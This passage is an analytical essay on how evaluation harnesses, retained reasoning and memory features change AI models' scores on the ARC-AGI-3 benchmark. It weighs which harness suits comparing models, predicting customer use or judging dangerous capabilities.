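The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of the game vc33. A model that took as many would no longer see its first moves on that level by the time it finished, and it would already have lost the easy early levels that introduce the rules.

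OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the software summarises a long conversation instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published only a combined score for the two changes, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is confounded because OpenAI used the public games and its own harness, while Opus 5's score is official. The official gap between the two models may also be confounded, since the article raises the possibility that ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

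François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, replied that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed. He accepted general settings that any customer could use and that nobody had developed for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but thought this was tolerable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

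This was less of a retreat than it might look, because *ARC-AGI-3* had already predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would become part of the services that companies sell. Its example was step-by-step reasoning, which outsiders first applied to a model as a technique and which was later built into OpenAI's o1. Retained reasoning and compaction fit that prediction well.

OpenAI's findings also cast doubt on the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5. A model is likely to keep reopening the same question if it no longer has access to what it just concluded. Lost reasoning may not explain everything, though, because ARC Prize's review used a special mode that asked GPT-5.5 for fuller explanations, and some of those may have carried over between turns. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* provides better evidence, reporting that GPT-5.5 scored up to 50.5% on the public games with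 a general harness. GPT-5.5 could clearly work out some of these games, so 0.43% was a poor guide to what it could do.

### How much is the harness worth?

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with its minimal Standard harness and with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning. The model's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those two scores came from different reasoning settings, and the gap between the harnesses varies across the full results.

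| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The Provider Adapter added between 36 and 80 points, so its effect can't be summarized in a single number. The effect of extra reasoning also depends on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort added 45.2 points with the Standard harness but 0.6 with the Provider Adapter. A reader would conclude that Astra needs to reason at length about unfamiliar games if they saw only the Standard scores, and that extra reasoning barely matters if they saw only the Provider Adapter scores.

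The second conclusion is weaker than it seems, because every Provider Adapter score is close to 100%. Reasoning might also help a lot with that harness on harder games. For the same reason, the size of each gap mostly depends on how badly Astra did with the Standard harness, and a harder benchmark could make the gaps larger or smaller.

Oddly, Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Perhaps a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, but this is a guess. Luck may also have contributed, since ARC Prize doesn't average scores over repeated runs.

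Extra help often costs more, as the scripted restarts did for GPT-5.5, but the Provider Adapter runs cost between 34% and 60% less than the Standard runs at the same reasoning setting. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. A model that can see its earlier conclusions doesn't have to work them out again.

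ARC Prize now publishes both results, one to compare models and the other to show what each model can do with its maker's own memory features. It still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

Publishing both scores doesn't stop people from mixing them up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The older score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize's own results table makes the same mistake easy, because it lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in one column without naming the harness for either.

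### A lost train of thought and a borrowed map

Whether retained reasoning counts as help depends partly on whether a model's memory is part of the agent. Suppose a woman plays one of these games under two conditions. In the first, she forgets her thoughts after every move. She can read a list of her moves and any notes she wrote, but she doesn't remember why she made a move or what she planned to try next. In the second, her memory works normally and the examiner gives her a map of the level.

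If the claim is that the forgetful player can work out an unfamiliar game, the map inflates her result because it gives her information she hadn't found out herself. Giving her back an ordinary memory doesn't inflate it, because she regains only what she had already found out.

ARC Prize tries to give people and models the same testing procedure, so that nobody benefits from extra information or advice. Its human testers had no scratch pad, but they kept their train of thought from one move to the next. If denying a model a scratch pad to match the human conditions also takes away its train of thought, the model has a disadvantage that no human tester had.

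A reasonable objection is that a model with a word-for-word record of its past reasoning may have an advantage over people, whose memory is less accurate. Compaction is probably closer to how people remember, since a summary loses detail.

Deciding what to write down is also a skill, and an agent doesn't need it when the harness keeps everything. Astra's Provider Adapter score would therefore be inflated as a measure of how well it takes notes. Astra does seem to take good notes sometimes. In one game, a single line recorded the turn number, its coordinates, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. But it lost 37 points with the Standard harness, which suggests that notes like this weren't always enough.

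Gemini had found every place on the text map in Joel Zhang's Pokémon harness, but software fitted the places together, so the map was partly Gemini's own record and partly outside help.

A memory can also be general or contain a strategy for one task. General memory stores whatever the agent puts into it, and would work equally well for a puzzle or a tax return. Zhang's boulder helper contained a prepared strategy for one kind of obstacle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes a general approach by Alexis Fox and colleagues that won first place in the competition's paper track. They gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history with code. The model got no advice about the games and still had to decide what to look for.

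Karten and colleagues' self-editing harness is general in the same way. If a developer filled the memory in either design before the test, it could serve as a strategy guide, so an evaluator should check what the memory contained at the start.

An agent may also write a specialised strategy for itself. ARC Prize tested Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. In a maze game called tu93, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict how patrols would move. These programs were as specialised as Zhang's boulder helper, but Astra wrote them during the test, after working out rules that nobody had told it.

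ARC Prize still treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers couldn't run code. This distinction matters when comparing the results with people's, but much less for the claim that Astra understood tu93, since a program can't predict the patrols unless its author has worked out how they move.

### A shared minimum for comparing models

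The best argument for a minimal shared interface is that it keeps developers from competing on harnesses when the aim is to compare models. If every developer could choose its own setup, the one with the most engineers might win. A shared interface also limits what an evaluator has to check. Readers can see what the model carried forward in its notes, whereas the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize.

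A minimal interface can also reveal differences that better conditions hide. The scores below come from Faisal's account of ARC Prize's December results, except Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, which comes from ARC Prize's results table and is presumably a Provider Adapter score.

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
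| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The three models score within 2.5 points of each other with their makers' memory features, but more than 31 points apart with the Standard harness, where Fable 5.2 leads. A buyer could reasonably want to know that Argon loses half its score when it has to rely on its own notes.

This position is weakened by the fact that the same interface doesn't put every model in the same situation. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a harness that discards it also tests how they cope with unfamiliar conditions. Fable 5.2 may keep better notes than GPT-6.2 Astra, or it may be more used to working this way, and we can't tell which from the scores.

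The interface also changes over time. When ARC Prize rewords its prompt, a later model may score higher than an earlier one partly because the new prompt includes a reminder to take notes. Retesting a few old models with each new prompt would show how much of the increase came from the wording.

### The deployed version for predicting use

OpenAI recommends comparing models using the settings that best match ChatGPT and Codex. The case for this is strongest when the goal is to predict what customers will get, because ChatGPT customers never use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that loses its plans after every action, as the one that scored 13.3% did. OpenAI also reports that it had previously traced a low score on a public benchmark to a harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

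A company has an interest in recommending the settings that produce its best scores. The recommendation can still be right, because anyone can check whether those settings are actually in use. TNW points out that the features in OpenAI's adapter are documented and open to any developer.

But not every developer uses them. In the same article, OpenAI advises developers to use its newer interface instead of an older one, retain reasoning and turn on compaction, which it would have little reason to do if everyone already followed this advice. A business whose software still discards the reasoning may get performance closer to the Standard score, so the higher score would mislead that business.

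Matching the harness also doesn't make the games resemble the customer's work. Testing with the Provider Adapter shows how well Astra learns closed puzzles with fixed rules when it can remember what it has tried. Someone who wants to predict how it will handle a company's accounts needs a test that includes work on accounts.

### The strongest setup for judging danger

Evaluators often use tests of dangerous capabilities to support a claim that a model can't do something, such as break into a well-defended network. A low score supports that claim only if the evaluator tried hard to get a higher one. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would find or build the best harness they could, rather than use one that made the model forget its plans.

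A weak setup can make a model look much less capable than it is. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. It scored 89.6% with the general harness in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* and 95.97% in Rodionov's agent with a written description of each game. The last two agents had tools, and Rodionov allowed more actions per level, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of harnesses. Still, treating 13.3% as the limit of the model's ability would have underestimated it by more than 80 points.

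That mistake does little harm in a puzzle game, but if the test had measured the ability to attack networks, a developer might have released the model because of its low score. We also can't assume that the developer would notice the mistake in time. Even OpenAI, which knows its own models better than anyone, published its explanation about three weeks after the date on GPT-5.6's entry in ARC Prize's results table.

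The UK's AI Security Institute already works partly this way. For example, it switched off the models' own safeguards for its Zero Energy test.

Evaluators can't prove that no better harness exists. Claude Opus 5's official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.2%, but according to TNW, the same model completed all the levels in a harness made by Nvidia. The two results probably come from different games, since outside developers can normally run only the public ones, but a gap that large is still a reason to be cautious about relying on the official score. When a model fails, evaluators can report which setups it failed in, how much computation it had and whether its score was still rising.

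ARC Prize objects that a specialised harness measures the intelligence of the people who designed it. That is acceptable for judging danger, because a criminal group may also contain clever people. But scores from the strongest setup are inflated when people use them for other purposes, such as predicting how a model will handle an ordinary customer's ordinary request.

### Will the same help be there later?

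In most of these cases, help is legitimate if it will also be present where the claim applies. Retained reasoning is legitimate for a claim about ChatGPT, but not for one about software that discards the reasoning. PRO-LONG's ability to run code is legitimate for a claim about coding agents, which normally have it, but not for a claim that Astra beat people under equal conditions.

The rule also applies to help from the environment, such as the missing defenders in the security tests. Restarting without penalty is legitimate for an agent that repairs a copy of a program, but it inflates the score of an agent that issues refunds.

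For dangerous capabilities, the rule requires evaluators to predict what help attackers will have. Evaluators can't know what harness someone will build six months later, and a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them. The cautious approach is to assume that attackers will have any help an evaluator can build.

Comparing the models themselves is even harder. Suppose someone asks whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is better at learning unfamiliar games. Customers will use each model with its company's memory features, so the rule supports using the Provider Adapter scores, on which GPT-6.2 Astra wins by 2.3 points. But those scores compare two products, and the question was about the models. A model never works without some software around it, so a claim about the model alone doesn't apply to any real setting, and the rule can't be used to decide which help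 to include.

The Standard harness removes help and puts Fable 5.2 ahead by 10.9 points, but this doesn't settle the comparison, because the result also depends heavily on how well each model writes notes, which may or may not be part of what the person meant by learning. Averaging the two harnesses would give Fable 5.2 about 89% and GPT-6.2 Astra about 85%, but that lead depends on weighting them equally. With three quarters of the weight on the Provider Adapter, Fable 5.2's lead would shrink to about one point, and with nine tenths, GPT-6.2 Astra would be ahead.
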